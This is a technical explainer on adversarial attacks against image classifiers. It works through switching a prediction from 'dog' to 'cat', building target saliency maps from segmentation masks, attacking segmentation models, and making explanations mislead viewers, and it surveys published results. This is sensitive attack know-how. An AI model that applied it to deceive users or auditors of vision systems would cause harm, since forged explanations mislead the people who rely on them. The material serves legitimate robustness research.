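Image files usually store brightness in whole levels. A change of 0.034 of a level rounds to zero, so the perturbation above would be lost when the attacker saved the file.

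The attacker can get around this by changing fewer values by more. At the average gradient, changing one value by one full level moves the margin by 0.01/255, or 0.000039. About 5,100 such changes, covering 3.4% of the values in the photograph, move it by 0.20. Choosing values whose gradients are three times the average reduces the number to 1,700. The budget is now one level, because ε measures the largest change to any value, but the average change is still at most 0.034 of a level.

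JPEG compression disrupts a perturbation more than rounding does because it discards fine detail. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, saved their attacked images as JPEG files and found that this removed much of the effect, though not always when the perturbation was larger. If a perturbation gives one animal only a slightly higher score than the other, compression can presumably undo it easily. But compression also slightly shifts the margin between the two scores in an unaltered photograph, which could switch the prediction if the scores are close enough.

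### Why the estimate fails for large margins

The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same as the image changes. In a real network it doesn't, because units inside the network switch on and off along the way. The next term in the approximation grows with the square of ε:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ·δᵢ·δⱼ

Here H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Raising the margin from 0.20 to 8 makes ε 40 times larger and the quadratic term 1,600 times larger. If the quadratic term was 1% of the linear term at the small margin, it is 40% at the large one, and it can help or hinder the attacker. Pixels that are already black or white can also change in only one direction. Projected gradient descent handles both problems better because it recomputes the gradient after every small step.

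Song and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 classes, and a network that can report several labels at once. In each of 1,000 photographs, they tried to remove one label that was present and add one that was absent, while keeping the other 18 unchanged. The single-step fast gradient sign method changed fewer than 10% of the chosen labels. An iterative attack called ML-CW changed 95% of them with a perturbation less than half as large. Another method, ML-DP, solved a linear approximation up to 20 times but changed only 29%, and its perturbations were the largest. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of satisfying many label constraints at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature. Their task is also much harder than only making the cat outscore the dog.

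### Three routes to the same switch

The attacker can reduce the margin of "dog" over "cat" by strengthening the evidence for "cat" on the cat, weakening the evidence for "dog" on the dog, or creating evidence for "cat" somewhere else, such as on the lawn.

The earlier 7 by 7 example, with 12 dog cells, 10 cat cells and 27 cells of background, can show all three. The cat map's total is 10 short of the dog map's, so a change of 10.8 in total is enough:

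| Change to the maps | Dog's logit | Cat's logit | Cat map's focus on the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 4.69 | 100% |
| Each cat cell rises by 1.08 in the cat map | 4.90 | 4.91 | 100% |
| Each dog cell falls by 0.9 in the dog map | 4.68 | 4.69 | 100% |
| Each background cell rises by 0.4 in the cat map | 4.90 | 4.91 | 96% |

The last three rows have the same margin and the same probabilities, so the output alone doesn't show whether the classifier found more evidence of a cat or less evidence of a dog. If the target is "airliner", the attacker can't strengthen evidence on the object, because the image contains no airliner, and has to rely on the other two routes.

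In practice, an attack that follows the gradient of the margin tends to both raise the cat's logit and lower the dog's, because that gradient combines the gradients of both logits. An attacker who wants only one of these effects has to add a constraint to the attack.

A method for doing so already exists for a related purpose. In 2024, Mahmood and Elhamifar, in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, looked for perturbations that change some labels and leave the rest alone. Their solution is to remove from the attack direction the part that would affect the other labels. Writing a for the gradient of the cat's logit and b for the gradient of the dog's, the same idea gives the direction

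u = a − [(a·b) / (b·b)]·b

A small step along u raises the cat's logit and leaves the dog's unchanged to first order, but the new evidence for the cat may lie outside the part of the image that shows it. To keep the evidence within that part, the attacker would also have to limit which pixels change or add a condition on the saliency map.

### What happens inside the network

Success rates do not show which route a real perturbation took. A researcher would have to check inside the network whether, for example, the patterns that respond to a dog's muzzle had weakened or those that respond to a cat's whiskers had strengthened. There is little evidence of this kind for images with several objects, and none of it establishes how a perturbation switches the prediction from one object in the image to another.

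The most relevant experiment manipulates the classifier's internal features directly. In *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, called a generator, to produce a perturbation for any photograph in one pass. The training loss compared the classifier's internal grids of features for the original and altered photographs. At each sampled location, it pushed the altered photograph's features away from the original features at that location and towards the original features from other locations. In a photograph of a person on a motorbike, for instance, the features at the person's head should come to resemble those of a tyre.

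This attack damages the evidence for every object and adds misleading evidence across the image. Its considerable success shows that small pixel changes can disrupt the link between a location and its features. But its untargeted form has no term for a chosen class, so it is poorly suited to switching a prediction from dog to cat.

Aich and colleagues also show class activation maps for a few photographs. After the attack, the maps highlight irrelevant regions, and Aich and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the classifier's focus. If each map is drawn for the class that the network currently predicts, part of the shift occurs only because the two maps show different classes, as described earlier.

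Song and colleagues magnified their perturbations and found that the noise roughly reproduced the original scene. This is weak evidence that the attack works mainly on the visible objects, because gradients tend to be large along edges, and a magnified perturbation would show outlines under any of the three routes.

### Whether the noise must lie on the chosen object

Nothing in the derivation requires the attacker to touch the cat. If the attacker may change only the pixels in a region R, the estimate becomes

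ε ≈ m(x) / Σ |gᵢ|, with the sum taken over the values in R

Suppose again that all gradients have the same size and the margin is 0.20. The cat's ten cells cover about a fifth of the grid, so a perturbation confined to them needs about 0.17 of a level. One confined to the 27 background cells needs 0.06, and one confined to a single corner cell needs 1.7. The background needs the smallest perturbation only because it covers the most cells. In real photographs, the gradients are probably larger on and around the animals, which would narrow the gap between the background and the cat or reverse it.

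Experimental evidence suggests that noise on one object can change what a model reports about another, but this evidence comes from object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (Li and Shafto, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts a sticker on a bench so that a self-driving car misses a stop sign. Because the sticker is nowhere near the sign, the person can claim it was only art.

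Li and Shafto tested five detectors on photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. In each photograph, they randomly chose one object as the target and another, whose box did not overlap the target's, to carry the noise. They then tried to make the target disappear, to make the detector give it a randomly chosen wrong label, or to disrupt the detector's output in general. All three kinds of attack worked at least some of the time on all five detectors. For example, noise on a sandwich made a detector miss a bottle, and noise on a sink made a detector label an oven as a microwave with a confidence of 0.96.

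Attacks succeeded more often when the detector was initially less confident about the target, when the object carrying the noise was larger, and when the two objects were closer together. All three results fit the formula for a region, since low confidence corresponds to a small margin, a larger object adds more terms to the sum, and nearby pixels tend to have more influence on the target. When Li and Shafto put the noise in an arbitrary square instead of restricting it to an object, success rates rose severalfold, especially for large squares near the target.

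In the main experiments, however, the attacker could set the chosen pixels to anything from black to white, so a person would plainly see the noise. A separate set of runs limited each change to 0.05, or about 13 levels. The study therefore shows that changing pixels on one object can affect the prediction for another, but not that this works at the tiny budgets calculated above.

A classifier should be easier than a detector to attack with noise placed away from the target object. A detector attaches each label to a box, so noise on the sandwich can change the bottle's label only by changing what the network computes for the bottle. A classifier with average pooling adds up evidence from the whole grid, so extra "cat" evidence on the lawn counts as much as the same amount on the cat.

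### Tests on classifiers that report several labels

The closest experiments to a label switch use multi-label classifiers. These replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class:

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(c)))

In a multi-label classifier, the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the classifier can report both the dog and the cat, usually by listing every class with a probability above 0.5. Mahmood and Elhamifar point out that an attacker who turns off one label in such a classifier may change none, several or all of the other labels, whereas turning off the label in a single-label classifier automatically turns another on.

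The sigmoid keeps the classes in the order of their logits, so an attack that changes the ranking of two classes must reverse the margin between them, just as a label switch does. An attack that moves a class across the 0.5 threshold must instead move that class's logit across zero, regardless of the other classes' scores.

Song and colleagues tried to demote the label "person" in 100 photographs from VOC 2007 that had at least two labels, including "person". They tried to promote "sheep" in another 100 photographs without a sheep. They measured the perturbation by its root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared change to a pixel value, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255.

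One attack, Rank I, considers only how the classes rank. For "person", it stops once that class scores below every other class present in the image. The average RMSD was 0.14. For "sheep", it stops once that class outranks every other absent class, which is easier than making it the top prediction. The average RMSD was still 3.04, about 22 times as large.

Changing about 2% of the pixel values by one level each would give an RMSD of 0.14, so the result agrees with the claim that a switch between present classes can survive rounding. The average may understate the perturbation needed, because "person" may already have ranked below the other objects in some of the photographs, which would then have needed no change. If that was true of half of them, the average for the rest would be 0.28, still less than a tenth of the figure for "sheep".

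The difference is much smaller for the ML-CW attack, which has to move a class across the 0.5 threshold. It removed "person" in 93% of photographs with an RMSD of 1.57 and added "sheep" in 92% with an RMSD of 1.93, so making the network miss a visible person was almost as hard as making it report a sheep that wasn't there. Changing the order of the objects present took only a small perturbation, and after Rank I had done so, "person" still scored above 0.5 in 98 of the 100 photographs. A single-label classifier reports only the highest-scoring class, so changing the order would be enough for an attacker.

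Later work attacked systems that report the k labels with the highest scores. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) tested such attacks on 1,000 photographs each from VOC 2012 and COCO. In its targeted attacks, the k labels that the attacker wants must all be absent from the photograph, so none of the attacks switches the prediction from one visible object to another. The results are still evidence about score margins, because the researchers chose the absent classes in three ways. With k = 3 on VOC, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time for the absent classes that already scored highest, 89.8% for random ones and 75.8% for those that scored lowest. The average perturbation also grew by half from the easiest to the hardest case. A second visible object would normally score higher than any absent class, so it should be an even easier target. Hu and colleagues suspect that "dog" is easier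 to change to "cat" than to "airplane".

Their untargeted attack, which pushes every correct label out of the top k, succeeded in at least 98% of cases on both datasets. On VOC, however, it usually left at least one correct label just below the cutoff. An attack designed for the top three succeeded 99.6% of the time by that measure, but only 3.6% of the time when measured on the top five. A minimal label switch would similarly leave "dog" in second place, just below "cat".

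Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, come nearest to an attack on the choice between present objects. Their concern is that a system's owner will suspect an attack if all the correct labels vanish at once. They therefore push a chosen present class out of the top k and at the same time raise the other present classes to fill the gap. Ignoring the penalty on the size of the perturbation, their loss adds two terms:

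[highest score among the chosen classes − score ranked k+1]₊ + [score ranked k − lowest score among the other present classes]₊

Negative values inside the brackets with a plus sign count as zero. If k is 1, "dog" is the chosen class and "cat" is the only other present class, then both terms are zero exactly when "cat" has the highest score, which is a label switch. Sun and colleagues' main experiments, on COCO and a collection of web photographs called NUS-WIDE, use values of k from 2 to 10, so they tested the principle but not this case.

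With "person" as the chosen class and k = 3 on COCO, the attack removed an average of 1.00 chosen label per photograph from the top three. The number of correct labels in the top three fell by only about 0.3, compared with 1.3 for Hu and colleagues' untargeted method. The perturbation was also smaller, with an average ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of 1.23, compared with 1.58 for the untargeted method. This is good evidence that an attacker can suppress one visible object and promote others at the same time, and that doing so takes a smaller perturbation than bringing in absent classes. However, every photograph had at least four correct labels, so there were always enough other present classes to fill the top three.

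Mahmood and Elhamifar address another way to detect an attack. If an attack removes "vehicle" but leaves "car", the labels contradict each other, because a car is a vehicle. Their method uses a hierarchy of classes to find which related labels must also change. With a perturbation budget of 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 levels, a simple attack changed a single chosen label in nearly every VOC photograph for all three models they tested. Its output was consistent with the hierarchy only 53% to 76% of the time, compared with 96% to 99% for their method. Their definition of an attack includes both removing present labels and adding absent ones. The published averages do not separate the two, but the illustrated examples all remove present labels. A single-label classifier that switches from "boxer" to "tiger cat" produces no such contradiction, because it reports only one label.

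The table sets the main results side by side. The measures of size differ, so they are comparable only within a study.

| Study and data | What had to happen | Class the attacker promotes | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, VOC 2007 | "person" ranks below the other present classes | present | RMSD 0.14 | about 0.2% of label pairs in the wrong order |
| Song and colleagues, VOC 2007 | "sheep" scores above 0.5 | absent | RMSD 1.93 | 92% |
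| Hu and colleagues, COCO | three lowest-scoring absent classes fill the top three | absent | not limited in advance | 91.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, COCO | "person" leaves the top three | other present classes | ℓ2 norm 1.23 | 1.00 chosen label removed per image |
| Mahmood and Elhamifar, NUS-WIDE | one chosen label changes, consistently | present and absent not separated | 2.6 levels | 85% to 96% |
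| Aich and colleagues, VOC 2007 | every label becomes wrong | absent | 10 levels | accuracy falls from 83% to 57% |

Aich and colleagues' figure, which is for a white-box attack on the network ResNet-152, looks weak beside the others despite the larger budget. Their generator has a harder task because it must produce a perturbation in one pass, without optimising it for each photograph. They also tried a targeted version meant to make a classifier report "person" for every image. With a budget of 16 levels it reached only 35%, hardly better than two older generators. Many photographs in their datasets contain people, so this test mixes images where the target is present with images where it is absent.

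They also used the generator to attack ordinary single-label ImageNet classifiers that had played no part in its training. A generator trained on VOC reduced the accuracy of one such classifier, also a ResNet-152, from 77% to 51%. Some of the new errors may be label switches, such as "desktop computer" to "monitor" in a picture of both, but the published accuracy is not enough to determine how many.

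## How a target saliency map is built from a segmentation model

An attacker who wants to control the saliency map as well as the label must specify the desired map in advance. This target saliency map is a grid with one number for each part of the image. If the map for "tiger cat" is to cover the cat, the attacker needs to know which pixels show the cat, and a segmentation model can identify them. The remaining steps in building the target are standard, but no published study appears to have combined the steps for photographs with two correct labels, so the worked example below uses invented numbers.

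### What a segmentation model returns

A segmentation model assigns pixels to objects or classes. It usually returns each mask as a grid the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel inside the mask and a 0 everywhere else.

Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, so two cats lying side by side form a single region. Instance segmentation gives each cat its own mask. Models of both types have traditionally used a fixed list of classes. In promptable segmentation, the user indicates what to segment, for example by clicking on it, drawing a box around it or naming it.

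The best-known promptable models are Meta's Segment Anything family. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, SAM, which processes the image once and then needs about 50 milliseconds for each click or box. A click can be ambiguous, since a point on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A model with only one output would average the possible masks, so SAM returns three, typically for a whole object, a part and a smaller part, and estimates the quality of each. These masks show only the shape of a plausible object and carry no class label (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust SAM*). SAM 2 extended the method to video.

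The model in *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and returns a separate mask for each match, along with a single mask that merges them. It also estimates the probability that the named thing is anywhere in the image, and multiplies each candidate's score by that probability. If the probability is 0.5, a candidate with a score of 0.9 ends up at 0.45, below the cutoff of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use in their tests. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes the change from SAM 2 as one from spatial interaction to semantic inference, because the user no longer has to indicate a location in the image.

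SAM 3 still makes many mistakes on difficult phrases. On a benchmark where three people annotated every pair of image and phrase, it scored 54.1 out of 100, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier model and an estimated 72.8 for humans. The score combines how well a model decides whether the named thing is present (0.82 for SAM 3, 0.94 for humans) and how well it draws the masks (65.9 for SAM 3, 77.0 for humans). Segmenting a cat in plain view is presumably much easier than segmenting what the average phrase in this test describes.

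### From a mask to a grid of weights

The attacker first chooses the cat and obtains its mask by clicking on it in SAM or typing "cat" into SAM 3. If the photograph shows two cats, SAM 3 returns a mask for each. Merging the two masks is usually better, because the classifier's logit for "tiger cat" can draw on both animals.

The attacker then has to match the mask to one of the classifier's classes. ImageNet has no class called "cat", but it has five classes for domestic cats, including tiger cat, tabby and Siamese. The attacker can pick the one with the highest logit on the unaltered photograph, since it will probably need the smallest perturbation. Using the classifier's class names as prompts for the segmentation model is risky because, as Carion and colleagues note, "mouse" can mean an animal or a device. ImageNet's "mouse" is the device, and ImageNet also has two classes called "crane",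 a bird and a machine.

The mask may be a different size from the classifier's input. SAM 3 can process an image at about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, while the classifier often receives a cropped version of 224 by 224. The attacker has to crop and shrink the mask in exactly the same way as the photograph, or the target saliency map will not line up with the object.

Next comes the grid of the saliency method. A cell of the 7 by 7 grid contains 1,024 pixels. The simplest conversion gives each cell the share of its area that the cat covers and then divides by the total:

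c(cell) = (cat pixels in the cell) / 1,024

T(cell) = c(cell) / (sum of c over all 49 cells)

Suppose the cat is a rectangle 96 pixels wide and 128 pixels tall, with edges that line up with the grid. It fills 3 columns and 4 rows, or 12 cells. Each has a coverage of 1 and therefore a weight of 1/12, or about 0.083, in the target. The other 37 cells have a weight of zero.

Now move the cat 16 pixels to the right. It spans four columns but covers only half of each cell in the two outer ones. Eight cells have a coverage of 1 and eight a coverage of 0.5. The total is still 12, so the weights in each of the four rows are

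1/24, 1/12, 1/12, 1/24

Rounding each cell's coverage to 0 or 1 would make this target unstable. The target would have 16 cells with a weight of 1/16 each if half-covered cells count as cat, or 8 cells with a weight of 1/8 each if they don't. Moving the cat by one pixel could therefore change the rounded target a lot, but it would barely change the fractional weights.

The fractions already soften the target's edge on the grid, but the attacker may compare the two maps at full resolution. Software usually enlarges a coarse map by bilinear interpolation, as Jiang and colleagues do with Grad-CAM, so the values change gradually from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next. No attack can make a map like this reproduce the cat's sharp outline.

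The attacker can avoid the mismatch by comparing the maps on the 7 by 7 grid or by blurring the mask. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024), which is about experiments that cover parts of an image, describes two ways to make soft masks. One is to enlarge a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones. The other is to apply a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it and works for a mask of any shape.

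Softening lowers the measured focus on the cat below its value on the grid. If the attacker uses bilinear interpolation to enlarge the 12-cell target from the aligned example, about 14% of the target's total value falls outside the rectangle. A saliency map that matched the target perfectly would therefore have a focus of only about 86%, measured against the original mask.

So far the dog's cells are zero, like the lawn's, so evidence left on the dog is penalised no more than the same evidence left on the grass. An attacker who wants the map to avoid the dog in particular can give its cells a negative value, such as −1. If the saliency method produces both positive and negative values, this target means that the dog should count as evidence against "tiger cat". Grad-CAM can't produce negative values, but the −1 still has an effect. If the attack minimises the squared difference between map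 and target, the gradient with respect to a cell's value M is proportional to M when the target is 0 and to M + 1 when the target is −1, so with −1 it stays large even when little evidence is left on the dog.

Negative values also complicate the final step, normalisation. If the dog covered 12 cells at −1 and the cat 12 cells at 1, the values would sum to zero, and dividing the map by that sum would fail. The attacker can instead divide by the sum of the positive values, or keep the target at zero on the dog and add a separate penalty to the loss. Either way, the classifier's map needs the same normalisation as the target. Otherwise the attack may use its perturbation budget to make the whole map brighter or dimmer without moving saliency from the dog to the cat.

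### Is the evidence inside the outline?

A mask shows where the cat is, but the classifier may use only part of the cat, or things around it.

Suppose the classifier recognises cats by their faces, and the face fills 2 of the cat's 12 cells. The unaltered map for "tiger cat" might then put half of its value on each of those two cells. Its focus on the cat is 100%, but it overlaps by only a sixth with a target map that gives each of the 12 cells 1/12. The attack would count most of this map as error and use part of its perturbation budget to move evidence to the flank and tail.

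The conflict is more serious when the classifier relies on the background. If a quarter of the class activation map for "tiger cat" lies on the sofa under the cat, removing that evidence lowers a logit of 4.69 to 3.52. The attacker wants the cat's logit to rise, but the evidence on the cat itself would have to grow by a third just to return the logit to 4.69.

Even a segmentation model can need pixels outside an object to segment it. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) starts from a region focused on the object and widens it until the model can segment the object. The resulting region is sufficient for the task and can extend beyond the outline that the model draws.

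Before using a mask of the whole object as the target, an attacker can check whether the classifier relies on the whole object. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes a search for a small, smooth region that keeps a chosen output high while the rest of the image is blurred. If the region for "tiger cat" is the face, a mask of the face is a better target than a mask of the whole animal. Such a mask may take some effort to get. In an example from *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024), a user wants only the skin of a face, but SAM's mask for the whole face includes the hair.

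SAM 3 handles one phrase at a time, so its masks for "cat" and "dog" may overlap, for example if the cat is lying across the dog. The attacker then needs a rule for dividing the shared pixels, such as giving each pixel to the phrase with the higher probability.

No such rule works for a part and its whole. In a photograph of a keyboard, the space bar belongs to both "computer keyboard" and "space bar", which are separate ImageNet classes. An attacker who promotes "computer keyboard" and penalises the space bar produces a target with a hole near the bottom. If the attacker promotes "space bar" instead, penalising the whole keyboard also penalises the space bar that the map should highlight. Zero is safer than −1 here, and the pixels that the two objects share should keep their positive weight.

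The last limit is the resolution of the grid. If the cat fills the left half of a cell and the dog the right half, both their targets give that cell a positive weight, but the saliency map has only one number for it. A tennis ball 20 pixels wide in the dog's mouth may lie entirely within one cell and cover less than a third of it. The target for "tennis ball" is then a single cell that mostly shows the dog's face. A map could match this target perfectly whether the classifier had used the ball or the dog's muzzle, and only a method with a finer grid can separate the two.

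### Masks as saliency maps in training

Researchers have used masks in place of saliency maps before, but to train classifiers to resist attacks. In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020) treated a mask or a bounding box as "weak saliency", with a value of +1 inside the object and −1 outside. Adversarial training normally requires a new attack on every training image, which is slow. Instead of running the attack, they changed each pixel value by 8 brightness levels, at first in a random direction and later increasingly in the direction opposite to the mask's value.

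Applied literally, this rule darkens the object and brightens the background. A real gradient has both positive and negative values within the object, so the mask is a crude substitute. The results are also modest. The table shows accuracy on Flower-17, a small set of flower photographs with masks, under projected gradient descent at two budgets.

| Training method | Budget of 1 level | Budget of 3 levels |
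|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.2% | 34.2% |
| With random noise | 64.6% | 36.2% |
| With masks as saliency | 66.2% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial training with random noise | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| Adversarial training with masks as saliency | 78.7% | 75.0% |

Random noise alone accounts for almost half of the gain over ordinary training that Mangla and colleagues present as evidence for their method. On Tiny ImageNet, where they used bounding boxes, the method beat noise by at most 0.3 percentage points. The masks helped more when combined with adversarial training. The experiment gives some evidence that an object's location is useful information about a classifier's weaknesses, but they did not test whether the mask resembles the classifier's actual saliency map.

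Another approach is to train the classifier so that its maps fit the objects. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) tests an attack on a network trained with segmentation annotations to improve its Grad-CAM maps. The attacker can freely repaint a small patch of the image, and tries to make the network report the class it had originally given the lowest probability while keeping the patch out of the Grad-CAM map. The attack succeeded on photographs from PASCAL VOC, so training with the annotations had not made the map a reliable sign of what caused the prediction.

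### Other ways to choose a target

A segmentation mask is only one possible target. The alternatives differ mainly in how they set the location that the map should highlight.

| Source of the target | What sets the location | Main drawback for the dog and the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mask | the cat's outline | the evidence may lie elsewhere |
| Map of another image | an object in the other image | it may not line up with this cat |
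| Fixed shape | the attacker's choice | it looks suspicious |
| Human annotation | a person's judgement | it takes time |
| Word or phrase | the model's own match between text and image | the attacker has little control over the exact place |
| The classifier's map for "tiger cat" | the evidence in the unaltered photograph | it may include part of the dog |

An attack can in principle aim at any of these maps. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduces AttaXAI, a black-box method that changes an image slightly so that its explanation fits any target the attacker supplies. It is harder to choose a target that a viewer will believe. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), the attacker alters the model so that a hidden trigger in the image produces a chosen explanation. One of the targets is a square, which the paper concedes an analyst would notice. A cat-shaped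 target placed over a cat in the image would not stand out in this way.

Human annotation may give a more accurate outline, and a person can mark the face alone if that is where the evidence lies. Drawing masks is slow, though "Segment Anything" reports that annotators using SAM took only 14 seconds per mask, 6.5 times faster than mask annotation for COCO. Even a careful outline leaves doubts about where the classifier's evidence lies.

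A more recent attack uses a phrase instead of a mask to set its target. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attack CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their maps divide an image into a 7 by 7 grid and show how similar each cell is to a phrase. In one example, they move the highlighted region of a photograph from the bench towards "ground" while CLIP still reports "bench". The attack raises the similarity between the target phrase and the cells that already match it best, and lowers it for the other cells.

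Babadi and Karimipour measured success by the overlap between the most highlighted parts of the map before and after the attack. On ImageNet the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 would mean no movement. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, it was 0.73 to 0.87, which means much of the map stayed in place. The overlap measures how far the map moved but not whether it reached the ground, which a mask would have allowed them to check.

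The classifier's own map for "tiger cat" is a poor target for testing whether an attack can move the classifier's focus. The map already matches the target before the attack begins, so the attack only has to switch the label to "tiger cat" for the displayed map to match the target. This map is otherwise the most natural target, because it shows where the classifier's evidence for the class lies, and it probably needs the smallest perturbation.

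One way to combine the two sources is to multiply the classifier's map by the mask and normalise again. If the cat map has 50% of its weight on the cat's face, 30% on the rest of the cat and 20% on the dog, the result has 62.5% on the face, 37.5% on the rest of the cat and nothing on the dog. This keeps the classifier's emphasis on the face while removing the evidence that the attacker wants to hide.

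### When a defender relies on the same masks

A defender could use segmentation to check whether the saliency map for a reported class, such as "tiger cat", falls on the cat's mask. Passing this check is weak evidence that the image is unaltered, because an attacker who built the target map from that mask has already optimised the saliency map to pass. The attacker also computes the mask from the original photograph, whereas the defender has only the altered one, and the alteration can disrupt the segmentation model too.

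*DarkSAM* (2024) introduced a single perturbation that stops SAM from segmenting objects across many images and prompts. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that DarkSAM reduced SAM's average performance by 98.25% but SAM 2's by only 22.26%, on video data with a perturbation budget of 10 levels. They attribute the difference to SAM 2's use of the initial prompt and of earlier frames, though neither explanation fully applies to a single photograph. Their own attack on SAM 2 left an average overlap of about 40% between the model's masks and the correct ones on still images with point prompts.

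SAM 3 was no safer once an attack targeted it directly. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), by Zhou, Hu and colleagues, much the same group, lowered the model's estimate that the named object is present. With text prompts, a single perturbation for all images, again limited to 10 levels, cut the average overlap from 87.54% to 0.07%. The attack was slightly less effective with box prompts, leaving an overlap of 4% to 8% on three other datasets. Distorting the images as a defence reduced the overlap on unattacked images from about 70% to 40%, while the overlap on attacked ones stayed below 15%.

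Switching the label between two visible objects may take a far smaller perturbation than these budgets allow. A tiny perturbation computed only for the classifier will probably leave SAM 3's masks nearly intact, since DarkSAM transferred poorly even to SAM's direct successor. Meta publishes SAM 3's weights, so an attacker can optimise one perturbation against both models, but it will probably have to be larger.

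Making every mask disappear would also be a poor way to hide a label switch, because a defender who sees the label "tiger cat" but gets no mask for "cat" has an obvious reason to look more closely. Removing only the dog's mask, or stretching the cat's mask over the dog, would be more useful to the attacker. If the cat's mask covered the dog, the attacker wouldn't have to move the saliency map at all, since a map that lies entirely on the dog would have a focus of 100% on the supposed cat.

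There is some evidence that attackers can reshape masks as well as erase them. *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2024) describes perturbations that break SAM's large segments into fragments and expand its small ones. It is a more specific task to stretch one chosen object's mask over another while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

Comparing masks from several prompts may expose a simple attack. Long and colleagues found that projected gradient descent could ruin the mask from a click without ruining the mask from a box. They then built an attack on the features shared by both prompts, and counted it as successful only if both masks overlapped the originals by less than 50%. As a defence, they retrained 512 of SAM's roughly 94 million parameters on attacked images, and report that this improved the overlap by at least 15% against various attacks.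 This defence trains SAM to recover the correct mask from an altered image, but it doesn't help when the mask is correct and the attacker has fitted the saliency map to it.

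## Steering the saliency map and the prediction together

An attacker with a target map for the cat wants one perturbation to make the classifier report "tiger cat" and make the saliency map for "tiger cat" match the target. Researchers have achieved each goal separately, and some have combined them on ordinary ImageNet photographs. No one appears to have published a success rate for achieving both on photographs with two correct labels, using target maps from a segmentation model.

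### One loss for two goals

The usual method is to add a penalty for the map to the loss for the label and reduce the sum. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), use this form for a family of attacks called ADV². For the dog and the cat it becomes

minimise −log p(cat) + λ · D, where D = Σ [M(cell) − T(cell)]²

while no pixel value changes by more than ε

The first term is the ordinary targeted loss, which falls as the cat's probability rises. In the second term, M is the saliency map for "tiger cat" on the altered image, T is the target map, and the sum runs over all cells. Each map is normalised to sum to 1. The weight λ sets how much a mismatch between the maps counts relative to a low probability for the cat.

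Take the earlier example in which the cat map puts half its value on each of two face cells, while the target gives 1/12 to each of the cat's 12 cells. The two face cells are off by 5/12 and the other ten by 1/12, so

D = 2 · (5/12)² + 10 · (1/12)² = 0.42

With a margin of 0.20, the label term is log(1 + exp(0.20)) = 0.80. At λ = 1, the two terms are similar in size. At λ = 0, the map term disappears and the attack is ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) aimed at the cat. At λ = 1,000, the map term is 417 and the label term is still 0.80, so the attack may produce a nearly perfect cat map while the classifier still reports "boxer".

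PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so where the label and map gradients for a pixel value have opposite signs, the step follows whichever is larger in magnitude after the map gradient is multiplied by λ. Suppose the label gradient is 0.02 and the map gradient is −0.05. At λ = 0.1 the sum is 0.015, so the attack lowers the pixel value, which reduces the label term. At λ = 1 the sum is −0.03, so the attack raises the value, which reduces the map term.

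The balance also shifts as the attack proceeds. If the other 998 classes are negligible, the gradient of the label term is the gradient of the margin multiplied by p(dog). At the start, p(dog) is 0.55. Once it has fallen to 0.01, the map term controls most of the remaining changes. If those changes raise p(dog) again, the label term regains its influence. In a switch between two visible animals, the map term should become dominant early, because the initial margin is small.

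The second term should use the cat's map from the first step onward. Zhang and colleagues define the map as an explanation of whatever the classifier currently predicts. The classifier predicts the dog in this photograph until the label switches, so an attack on that map would start by reshaping the dog's map. An attacker who expects viewers to ask for both maps could add a third term that keeps the dog's map on the dog.

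With class activation maps, the label term can become unnecessary. The cat's logit is the mean of its map, so an attacker who doesn't normalise the maps could set a target of 12 cells with the value 21. A perfect match would give the cat a logit of 252/49, or 5.14, which is higher than the dog's 4.90 as long as the dog's logit doesn't rise. Normalising discards the map's overall strength, so matching the target would no longer determine the cat's logit.

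### Why gradient maps need second derivatives

To reduce D, the attacker has to know how each pixel affects the map. If the map is itself a gradient, M(p) = ∂z(cat)/∂x(p), this requires a second derivative:

∂M(p)/∂x(q) = ∂²z(cat) / ∂x(p)∂x(q)

In a network built from ReLU units, the derivative of a gradient saliency map with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with a jump at zero. Between jumps, each logit is a linear function of the pixels, so its gradient is constant. A larger step may cross many jumps and change the map a lot, but the derivative cannot be used to choose the direction of that step.

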